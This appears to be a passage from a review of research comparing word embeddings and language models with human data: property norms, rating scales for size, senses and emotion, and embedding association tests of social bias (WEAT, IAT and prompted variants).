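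GloVe and word2vec tended to do badly on the same properties (their scores correlated at 0.83), although they had learned from different texts with different algorithms. Text in general may lack the information, but Lucy and Gauthier point out that gaps in the norms could also explain the result. If nobody listed "is curved" for a hook, the classifier is trained to treat hooks as not curved, whichever vectors it uses. Lucy and Gauthier could not separate the two explanations with norms of this size.

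Other researchers have disagreed about how much perceptual information text contains. *Redundancy in Perceptual and Linguistic Experience* (2011) argued that psychologists had underestimated the perceptual information in word statistics. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) cites later work that, like Lucy and Gauthier, found that language models capture perceptual properties less well than encyclopedic and functional ones.

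### Predicting properties of a word in a sentence

A static embedding gives "hose" the same predicted properties whether the word means a garden pipe or stockings. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, used hidden states from BERT, an early Google language model, which vary with context. They collected up to 200 occurrences of each word from a corpus of British English, and either averaged the hidden states or grouped them into five clusters to allow for different uses. They then trained maps from these representations to the norms, as Făgărășan and colleagues had done.

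For whole words, BERT was hardly better than static embeddings on the McRae norms, with a best mean average precision of 0.34 compared with 0.33 for GloVe. The results for the Buchanan norms are unclear because the paper's text reports no improvement over GloVe, but its table gives 0.37 for the best BERT map and 0.26 for the best GloVe map.

With hidden states, the same map also works on a single occurrence of a word. The McRae norms have separate lists for the meanings of 20 ambiguous words, such as "hose", which can mean a tube for water or a garment. Chronis and colleagues left these words out of training and predicted properties for each occurrence from its hidden state in a sentence. The best maps reached an average precision of 0.50 against the list for the correct meaning.

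Chronis and colleagues then looked at a much subtler difference. "A beautiful three days" and "three beautiful days" contain nearly the same words, but linguists argue that the first phrase treats the days as a single unit. "He played a boring five songs", for example, sounds wrong if he played a good one in between. They compared 1,000 sentences of the first type with their ordinary versions. In the first type, the Buchanan properties that rose most for the noun were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow", while "animal", "leg", "child" and "human" were among those that fell most. For "meals", the value of "measure" was 0.18 in "an ugly five meals" and 0.05 in "five ugly meals".

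The linguists' account predicts "measure", "one" and "unit". "Green" and "grow" have no obvious connection to it, and they may come from the map rather than BERT. A map trained on norms can only describe a word with the properties in those norms, and it always outputs some of them. With the McRae norms, the most distinctive properties for "fire" in compounds such as "fire brigade" included "has doors", "a bird" and "has feathers". Chronis and colleagues acknowledge they can't be certain which effects come from the language model and which from the map.

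### Wrong predictions and gaps in the norms

The usual scores count a predicted property as an error if it is missing from the norms, even when it is true. Herbelot and Vecchi list the 20 highest-ranked properties for "plum". Ten are in the norms, such as "grows on trees" and "has a pit". The other ten include "has a stem", "has vitamin C" and "is yellow", which are true of at least some plums, but also "is citrus", which is false. Derby and colleagues' top ten for "avocado" likewise include the reasonable "is healthy" and the unreasonable "is red".

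This means that a precision of 0.37 underestimates what the vectors contain, but we can't tell by how much from the norms alone. It also makes comparisons between kinds of property risky. If people mention some kinds less reliably than others, those kinds will score lower even if the vectors are equally good for all of them.

One remedy is to show people each property and ask whether it is true of the object. Suresh and colleagues did this for 10,545 concept-property pairs, such as "alligator" and "has ears", and collected at least five answers for each. People disagreed on about 40 percent of the pairs, so those pairs have no single human answer against which to judge a model.

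Asking people about every pair of concept and property is too expensive for large norms. 786 concepts and about 8,200 properties make 6.4 million pairs. Researchers have therefore used language models to write the lists or to check them.

### Lists written by a model

In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) had GPT-3 list properties for the 1,854 objects in THINGS. Each prompt contained three questions such as "What are the properties of a chair?", with answers taken from the McRae norms, followed by the same question about a new object. They repeated this 30 times with different examples, so that the number of runs that produced a property could stand in for the number of people who listed it. A program then split compound answers, merged synonyms and removed rare properties.

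The table compares the result with the human norms. Its last row covers the 317 concepts that all three sets share, and shows how well the similarities between those concepts' rows correlate with the human similarities from the odd-one-out task.

| Measure | McRae | CSLB | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 541 | 638 | 1,854 |
| Properties per concept | 13 | 36 | 67 |
| Correlation with human similarities | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

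GPT-3's lists are almost twice as long as the CSLB lists but predict human similarity judgments no better. The two sets explain largely the same part of the variation in those judgments, so the extra properties seem to add little that matters for similarity. The sets differed slightly within categories, with farm animals forming a clearer group in GPT-3's lists and dangerous animals forming a clearer group in the CSLB lists.

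Hansen and Hebart note that the examples in the prompt may have led GPT-3 to imitate the way people list properties, so its answers need not reflect all the information it learned. GPT-3's training data may also have included published norms. Hansen and Hebart did not check systematically whether the properties were true. Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023), in *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing*, report false answers from GPT-3, including that alligators are not green and that people can use them to suck up dust.

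### Lists checked by a model

Mukherjee and colleagues gave a model the easier task of judging properties that people had already listed. They asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, whether each of 764 properties was true of each of 129 animals, and did the same with 1,262 properties and 166 tools. Four people had already judged all of these pairs. To score the model, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

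d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true properties that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones it accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.93) is about 1.5. A model that accepts true and false properties equally often has a d′ of 0.

FLAN-T5 accepted many false properties. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced these errors by using the way properties occur together, as feathers and beaks do. They extracted about ten such patterns from the human norms, found the mixture of patterns that best fitted the model's answers for a new concept, and used that mixture to predict the concept's properties. An isolated false answer has little effect because it doesn't fit the pattern of the others. The corrected lists agreed better with people, especially for animals,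 even when the researchers left out 70 percent of the human data.

Suresh and colleagues used models to check properties on a much larger scale. They had 50 people list properties for 786 concepts, merged phrases with nearly identical meanings, and kept a random sample of about 8,200 properties. FLAN-T5 XXL then judged every pair of concept and property that nobody had listed, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that FLAN-T5 had accepted. This raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about 700. The share of properties that belonged to only one concept fell from 78 percent to 5 percent.

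The number of true properties among the 700 is uncertain. The procedure had a d′ above 3 on the 6,122 pairs that people had judged unanimously, but Suresh and colleagues do not report its hit and false-alarm rates. A d′ of 3 could mean 93 percent hits and 7 percent false alarms, or 75 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms. If about 7,500 of the 8,200 properties are false for a typical concept, the first combination would add about 500 false properties to its list, and the second about 75. The unanimous pairs are the easy ones, so the error rate on the rest is probably higher.

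The count of 700 per concept is puzzling. FLAN-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs, or 679 per concept, and adding the 20 that people had listed already gives about 700. Either GPT-4o rejected almost none of the pairs in the second check, or one of the figures comes from a different stage of the procedure.

Suresh and colleagues tested whether the longer, enhanced lists predicted human judgments better than the human lists despite containing false properties. They built 1,424 triplets on which the two sets of lists gave opposite answers. For example, "accordion" was closer to "geyser" than to "flute" in the human lists, but closer to "flute" in the enhanced lists. When 31 students judged the triplets, the majority agreed with the enhanced lists on 86.2 percent of them and with the human lists on the rest. The fastText vectors agreed with the majority on 60.4 percent.

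The added properties clearly contain information about similarity, but the human lists in this comparison were unusually weak. Fifty people described at most 75 words each, so each concept was described by fewer than five people on average, whereas the McRae norms required five people to agree on a single property. Random sampling then removed over half of the properties. An accordion can only end up next to a geyser if the lists contain almost nothing that accordions and flutes share. The 86.2 percent applies only to triplets chosen for this disagreement, so it can't be compared with accuracy on ordinary THINGS triplets. A harder test would use human lists that people had checked pair by pair, like the Belgian ones for tools and reptiles.

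## Ratings of words on scales of meaning

People who list the properties of a bear may leave out that it is large. Researchers can avoid such gaps by choosing the property themselves and asking people to rate every word on it, for example from small to large. Ratings also record degrees, so a horse can fall between a mouse and a whale.

### A direction for each scale

People can judge dolphins and alligators to be about the same size but very different in how dangerous they are, which a single cosine similarity can't show. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, recovered such judgments from static embeddings. They drew a line through the space of GloVe vectors from words meaning "small" to words meaning "large", and measured how far along the line each animal lies. The direction of the line is

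s = (large + big + huge)/3 − (small + little + tiny)/3

where each word stands for its vector. The size score of a word with vector w is its projection on that direction:

score(w) = (w · s) / ‖s‖

Suppose vectors had only two entries and we used one pair of opposites, with small = (1, 2) and large = (4, 6). Then s = (3, 4), which has length 5, and a horse at (4, 3) scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 4.8. The table adds three more animals and invented human ratings.

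| Animal | Vector | Size score | Human rating (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 5 |
| Horse | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 65 |
| Tiger | (−1, 7) | 5.0 | 55 |
| Whale | (7, 5) | 8.2 | 95 |

The horse's vector is much closer to the mouse's (a distance of 2.8) than to the tiger's (6.4). The horse and the tiger still have nearly the same size score, because the projection removes all differences perpendicular to the line. The scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings and put five of the six pairs of animals in the same order, reversing only the horse and the tiger.

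One pair of opposites gives only a rough direction, so it matters that each end of a scale has several words. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, compared the nine lines that join each of three words at one end to each of three at the other. On average, a line had a cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight lines for the same scale, and 0.10 with the mean of the lines for a different scale.

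The method also needs words from both ends of the scale. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto the "large" vectors alone, or the "small" vectors alone, the median correlation with human ratings was only 0.06. "Large" and "small" occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors share much that is unrelated to size. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

The full test covered 52 combinations of a category and a scale, such as animals by danger, sports by speed or clothing by cost, with 25 people rating each. The median correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47, and the median share of pairs in the right order was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Noise in the ratings explains little of the disagreement, because the averages from two halves of the raters typically correlated at 0.94. After adjusting for this noise, the median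 correlation was 0.52, so the projections accounted for about 27 percent of the variation they could have explained.

The correlations varied widely around the median. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors. Disagreement between people does not fully explain the lowest correlations, because the researchers had already dropped four combinations, including clothing by size, for which different people's ratings were almost unrelated.

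Some of the failures may come from the mix of training text rather than the method. A static embedding for "bear" combines the word's uses in articles about wildlife and in articles about falling share prices. *Context Matters* (Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues, 2019) trained one word2vec model on about 70 million words of Wikipedia articles about nature, and another on articles about transport. The resulting vectors predicted ratings such as the size of a bear better than vectors trained on general collections of text about a hundred times larger. A poor projection therefore doesn't prove that text lacks the information.

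### How the scales relate to each other

Ratings on different scales are correlated. For example, people who call a thing soft also tend to call it kind. Since the 1950s, psychologists using the semantic differential method have found that ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). If language models have a similar conceptual structure, the directions for "soft" and "kind" in their representations should point partly the same way.

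Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared model representations with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on 32 scales. They built a vector for each word from the hidden states of Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, averaged over four prompts such as a request to define the word. They used ten pairs of opposites to define a direction for each scale, then projected the word vectors onto it. The projections correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

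The more strongly two scales correlated in people's ratings, the higher the cosine also was between their directions in the model. The top three directions accounted for over 45 percent of the variation among the scales in the small model and over 33 percent in the large one. Any three would have accounted for 9 percent if all 32 directions had been at right angles, which is possible in a space with thousands of dimensions.

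The model's main direction of variation corresponded closely to evaluation (good versus bad) in the human data, but the second and third corresponded less well to their human counterparts. All three matched well only after an analysis combined them to maximize the correlations, which raises correlations somewhat even for unrelated data. A model that agreed with people about little besides good and bad would still reproduce some of the correlations between scales, such as the one between kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly.

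Some of this structure is present before the model has processed any context. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between human ratings and the fixed vectors that Gemma 3 models start from. When they applied whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between directions across the vocabulary, the average agreement with people fell by about 20 percent. The overlap between scales therefore seems to be part of why the vectors resemble human ratings.

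To find out whether the directions affect what a model does, Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the hidden states themselves, a technique called steering. They asked a model whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", for example, while moving the hidden state for "piano" towards "beautiful":

w′ = w + α‖w‖f

Here f is the direction from ugly to beautiful, scaled to length 1. α was 0.33, so the word's vector moved by a third of its length. If g is the direction from hard to soft, also of length 1, the word's position on that scale changes by α‖w‖ cos(f, g). With a cosine of 0.4, "piano" moves 0.4 times as far towards "soft" as towards "beautiful".

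That follows from geometry alone, which doesn't guarantee any change in the model's answers. But the probability of answering "soft" did change, roughly in proportion to the cosine. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with ratings, because it shows that the overlapping directions influence the model's judgments. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the effects in the 70-billion-parameter model were only about a tenth as large, even on the scale that the researchers were steering.

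### Scales for the senses and the body

According to theories of embodied cognition, sensory and bodily experience is part of a concept, so a person's concept of a flower includes its scent and the feel of its petals. These theories predict that a model trained only on text will agree with people less about sensation and movement than about qualities such as pleasantness. The usual reply is that people write about what they perceive, so text carries a lot of sensory information. In the McGovern Institute's *what words can convey* (2022), Evelina Fedorenko, a senior author of the projection study, argues that word statistics are a powerful source of knowledge even about things a person has never perceived.

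Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested the prediction with prompted judgments. (They are a different team from the Xu and Zhang who built vectors from definitions.) They used two large sets of ratings:

- For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words. The researchers used seven of the scales: valence (good or bad), arousal (exciting or calming), dominance (how much control the word makes a person feel), size, gender, concreteness and how easy the thing is to imagine.
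- For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words. They judged how much they experience each thing through six senses, one of which covers sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hand and arm.

The two sets have 4,442 words in common. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all much older than current models, received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. The researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because a model kept replying that it had no body.

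For each scale, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people with how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse than another person.

| Kind of scale | Number of scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General (valence, size and so on) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
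| Sensory | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The sensory and motor comparisons used far fewer pairs of people (105 for each sensory scale, compared with 22,730 for each general one). A real shortfall is harder to detect with less data, so the smaller samples should have made the lower rows look better, and the drop in those rows is probably real.

The paper's RSA results only partly fit its description of agreement falling step by step from general to sensory to motor scales. For the two OpenAI models, the RSA correlation with people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the sensory scales than on the general ones, and 0.20 to 0.22 lower on the motor scales. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both the sensory and motor scales, and the sensory and motor correlations didn't differ reliably from each other. Some individual motor and sensory scales also showed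 higher agreement than a general one. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 for the hand and arm and 0.76 for touch, compared with 0.64 for arousal, a general scale.

Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that the motor gap arises either because people rarely describe their movements in writing or because motor concepts depend on having a body. Both explanations predict low agreement, so the ratings can't show which is right. High agreement would also be limited evidence, because a model can rate "rose" high for smell based on what people write about smelling roses, without having anything that corresponds to the scent. And because GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read, a model's success wouldn't show that people could learn the same things from language alone.

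### The effect of training on pictures

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had trained only on text. But GPT-4 is also a generally better model than GPT-3.5, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that pictures helped. Xu, Peng and colleagues reasoned that a general improvement should raise agreement on all scales, while an effect of pictures should be largest on scales related to vision. They tested this in three steps:

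1. They measured how visual each of the 18 scales is by correlating it with the vision scale in the human ratings, ignoring the sign. The result was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.62 for concreteness, but only 0.01 for taste.
2. They converted each model's correlation r with people to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which gives more weight to gains near the top (from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.37, from 0.5 to 0.6 as 0.14). They then subtracted the text-only model's z from that of the model trained on pictures.
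3. They used the first measure to predict the second with a regression across the 18 scales.

The models' agreement with human ratings improved more on more visual scales. The degree to which a scale was visual explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 percent from PaLM 2 to Gemini.

This is an association across 18 scales, and it depends on the assumption that a better text-only model would improve evenly across them. That assumption may be wrong, because a larger model could learn more from text about concrete, visible things in particular. GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, which is almost unrelated to vision in people's ratings. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was 0.05 below.

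In the same paper, DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which makes the explanation harder to accept. The researchers cite this result as support for their conclusion that models struggle with sensory and motor scales, but it also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without pictures. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with pictures and once without. The companies that own GPT-4 and Gemini have not published enough about their training for outsiders to isolate the effect of pictures.

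### Emotion, animacy and social meaning

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) reports the largest gaps for animacy (whether a word relates to living things), emotion and socialness (whether it relates to dealings between people). If missing bodily experience were the main obstacle, perception and movement should show the largest gaps in this data too.

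Twenty Mandarin speakers and five prompted models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rated 766 nouns and verbs on ten scales. Seven of the scales were perception, movement, space, time, attention, causality and drive, which covers goals and needs. The researchers chose the scales partly based on work by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed describing word meanings by components that correspond to brain systems. *An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations* contains ratings of Chinese words in 14 similar domains. "Church" has relatively high ratings in that dataset on sensory and motor domains, and "safe" on abstract ones.

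Every model's word ratings correlated significantly with people's on every scale, except GPT-3.5's on causality. The relations among the scales differed somewhat between models and people. Animacy was distinct from the other scales in the models' ratings, while space was the most distinct in people's.

The large gaps come from brain recordings. The 766 words came from eight stories that one person told from memory in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. Twenty-two others heard the recordings in the same scanner. Hong and colleagues first predicted the speaker's brain activity from the ratings of the words being spoken, and then predicted the listeners' activity from that estimate. They measured what a set of ratings contributed as

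R² with the ratings − R² without them

where both predictions also used the sounds of the speech. With all ten scales together, the models' ratings contributed about as much as people's. The differences appeared when the researchers looked at the scales one at a time.

- Animacy differed most from the human version in which pairs of speaker and listener brain regions it linked.
- Emotion overlapped least with the human ratings. All five models' emotion ratings explained some brain activity that people's ratings on all ten scales did not.
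- Socialness explained extra activity in only two of the five models, so the evidence for a large gap is weaker.

The two measures give different results for animacy, which explained no extra activity in any model. The emotion result may also be partly due to how the researchers coded the ratings. People had rated emotion from −6 to 6, and the researchers rescaled this to the 1-to-7 range of the other scales, which put neutral words at 4. Most of the words were close to neutral, so the average was about 4.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 (compared with 1.7 for animacy). Moments without a rated word counted as 0. If the models' ratings had a similar distribution, the emotion scale mostly showed when somebody was saying a noun or verb, and the extra activity it explained might have little to do with emotion.

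GPT-4's valence ratings correlated 0.93 with people's in the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues, whereas emotion was a weak point in the study by Hong and colleagues. The first study compared the ratings directly, while the second used them to predict brain activity. A model can rate words much as people do and still differ in small ways that affect the prediction. The scales also differed, since Hong and colleagues used one for all the senses and one for all movement, which could hide a failure on smell or leg movements. Their words came from Mandarin stories and included many fewer strongly positive and negative words than the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, which cover a broad English vocabulary. A narrow range of ratings generally lowers correlations.

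Finding out how much each of these differences matters would require the same models to rate the same words on both sets of scales, ideally in both languages. Explaining the results also requires a more exact theory. Hong and colleagues attribute the emotion gap partly to the fact that text-trained models lack the bodily states that play a role in human feelings. By the same argument, models should agree poorly with people on valence and arousal, but GPT-4 agreed with individual people on those scales better than they agreed with each other.

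## Social and evaluative associations between words

A rating scale records only what people are willing and able to report. Someone who rates two ethnic groups as equally pleasant may still connect one more readily with unpleasant things. Psychologists try to measure these connections by timing how fast people sort words, and computer scientists have adapted the method to word vectors and then to prompted models.

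### Sorting speed and cosine similarity

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. Participants sort words as quickly as they can using two keys. In one round, they press the left key for flowers and pleasant words and the right key for insects and unpleasant words, so "tulip" and "peace" both go left. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant words. People usually sort more slowly in that round, and psychologists infer that they associate flowers more closely with pleasantness. Among 32 participants, the difference in average reaction time, on a log scale, was 1.35 standard deviations, compared with the 0.8 conventionally considered large.

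Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y), using two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). Each target word w gets a score:

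s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

The effect size is then

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose "rose" and "tulip" score 0.10 and 0.20, while "wasp" and "flea" score −0.10 and 0.00. The flowers' mean is 0.15 and the insects' mean is −0.05, so they differ by 0.20. Dividing this difference by the sample standard deviation of all four scores, 0.129, gives a d of about 1.55.

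If we divide every score by ten, the difference shrinks to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 0.0129, so d is still 1.55. The effect size therefore measures how consistently flowers score above insects, and d can be large even if all the associations are very weak. d also can't exceed 2, because a wider gap between the two groups increases the standard deviation as well.

To test for significance, the researchers divide the target words into two equal groups in different ways and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Four words allow six divisions, and only the original gives a difference of 0.20, so p = 1/6, or 0.17. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* that a large effect size does not guarantee a more significant result.

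### Eight human results in one set of vectors

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text and took their word lists from the human studies. They chose IATs that were about attitudes in society generally and had word lists available.

| Targets | Attributes | People tested | Human d | WEAT d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
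| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | career, family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | male, female | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | male, female | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness, physical illness | temporary, permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
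| Young people's names, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

All eight associations are statistically significant and have the same direction in the vectors as in people, but their relative sizes do not match. The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.02, and the association of men with careers and women with family is the weakest in people but the strongest in the vectors.

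Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two kinds of effect size are not directly comparable. The human d depends on differences in people's reaction times, and the WEAT d depends on differences between words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens the vectors to an average over everyone who wrote the text, so differences between the writers can't be observed. The table therefore shows agreement only about the direction of eight familiar associations, a much coarser match than a correlation over hundreds of items.

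The researchers also applied the test to names from a field experiment on hiring. In that experiment, economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with typically European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview than those with typically African American names. The vectors for the European American names were also closer to those for pleasant words, with a d of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

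A separate test compared the vectors with 2015 United States employment statistics for 50 occupations. The association between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation. An association between "nurse" and women can therefore come from text that describes the workforce accurately as well as from text that expresses an attitude.

### Rare names and the choice of words

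If word vectors reflect people's attitudes, vectors trained on text from more prejudiced places should show more bias. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested this with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a mix of tweets from all the areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They used the resulting vectors to calculate a WEAT score for each area. A higher score meant that the vectors linked typically Black names more closely with unpleasant words, relative to typically White names.

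The WEAT scores correlated at 0.23 with the average IAT scores of people in the same areas. Adjusting for poverty, education, population and region hardly changed this (0.22). But when the researchers adjusted for how often Black names occurred in the tweets relative to White ones, the coefficient fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The study therefore gives no good evidence of an association, though with 214 areas it could have missed a weak one.

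Van Loon and colleagues explain the original correlation by two properties of language and word vectors:

- People use positive words more often than negative ones.
- Word2vec tends to place words of similar frequency near each other.

A rare name is therefore closer to negative words, regardless of what people write about those who have it. Black names are rare in tweets from areas with few Black residents, so these areas get high WEAT scores for anti-Black bias. Areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment in surveys had slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.19), which is further evidence against using the scores to measure prejudice.

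The same problem may affect the comparison of names by Caliskan and colleagues. They dropped 18 of the 50 African American names because these were too rare in the web text, along with 18 European American names chosen at random. If the remaining African American names were also rarer on average, frequency could account for part of the effect size (d = 1.41). *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports that European American names also scored as more pleasant with much larger lists of emotion words. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual attribute words, but using more of these words doesn't remove any effect of rare names.

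Other results can depend heavily on the word lists. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that a researcher can make almost any word look gendered relative to another by choosing the right attribute words. The effect size d can also be large with very little evidence. With one target word on each side, d is always 1.41 or −1.41, unless the two scores are equal.

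Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different measure, which projects a word's vector onto a direction for gender, much as Grand and colleagues projected animals onto a direction for size. By this measure, word2vec did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the training text, but it did exaggerate the gender of words that are gendered by definition or already biased. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that most studies use short word lists and many include no neutral words for comparison. Without these, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between male and female names is larger than the differences between arbitrary sets of words.

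### What the human test measures

Agreement with the IAT is hard to interpret because psychologists disagree about what the test measures. Many have taken it to measure unconscious personal attitudes that people can't or won't express. But IAT scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report, and a 2015 paper by Frederick Oswald and colleagues says the scores predict discrimination with "small effect sizes of unknown societal significance".

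*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes another account, which has gained support over the last decade. On this account, people learn which things occur together in their surroundings, whatever they believe about them, and this makes some pairs easier to sort. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz (2022) found support for it using words that have little to do with social groups. People rate "cause" as neutral, but it often occurs near words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" often occurs near "peace" and "health". In indirect tests, people still associated such words with good or bad, depending on the words they usually occur near.

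If the IAT, like WEAT, reflects which things occur together, the two should agree. Their agreement would then be evidence that people and word vectors pick up similar statistics, but it would be little evidence about anyone's personal attitudes. If the IAT instead measures personal attitudes, it is less clear why an average over web text should reproduce its results. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias because people also state their opinions openly in writing.

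Two later studies provide stronger evidence of a link between text and IAT results than the eight effects above. Molly Lewis and Gary Lupyan (2020) measured gender associations in word vectors for 25 languages. Speakers of languages whose vectors linked men with careers more strongly also tended to show a stronger link on the IAT. The two measures therefore agree in strength as well as direction. But speakers of a language also share laws, schools and customs, so the correlation can't show whether language shapes the associations or only reflects them.

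Sudeep Bhatia and Lukasz Walasek (2023) combined word vectors with human ratings of words to predict people's implicit attitudes to a wide range of concepts. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on the attitudes people reported. Because the method was fitted to human ratings, the result shows only that the vectors contain information about implicit attitudes, whereas the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares distances between the original vectors.

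### Associations in sentences

Chandler May and colleagues (2019) adapted WEAT to contextual vectors by putting the words into sentences with as little other content as possible and comparing the vectors for whole sentences. They found some human associations but not others. Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan (2021) instead used many natural sentences for each word and got a distribution of effect sizes for each association rather than a single value. A WEAT result from one set of sentences may therefore not hold for another.

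Kurita and colleagues scored associations without using vectors, from the probabilities that a model gives to words in sentences such as "T likes A", where T might be "he" or "she" and A might be "math". This is closer to how a language model is used, since it produces words from probabilities.

The difference matters because associations between vectors may have no effect on behaviour. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no reliable relation between WEAT scores and the biases of programs that used the vectors. They note that researchers first used WEAT to show that vectors reproduce IAT results, and only later treated it as a predictor of bias.

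### Prompted tests

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted the IAT to prompted judgments. They gave models a shuffled list of words related to career and family, and told them to write a name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", after each word. The score is

(share of career words paired with "Ben") + (share of family words paired with "Julia") − 1

A model that pairs 6 of 7 career words with "Ben" and 5 of 7 family words with "Julia" scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A model that always writes "Ben" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a preference for one name doesn't count as a stereotype. Bai and colleagues found significant bias in the expected direction on 15 of the 21 stereotypes they tested, in models that showed little bias when asked directly.

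A high score is harder to interpret. Neither name is a correct answer for "salary", so a model may use the stereotype because nothing else in the prompt helps it choose. A person who knows the stereotype but rejects it might do the same. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing these scores with human IAT scores.

Apsel and Jones repeated the test on the 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. They ran each test 50 times and averaged the scores.

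| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The figures for Claude are the clearest evidence that reasoning can reduce the score, because the researchers changed only a setting on the same model. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, so other differences between the two models may explain part of the drop. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

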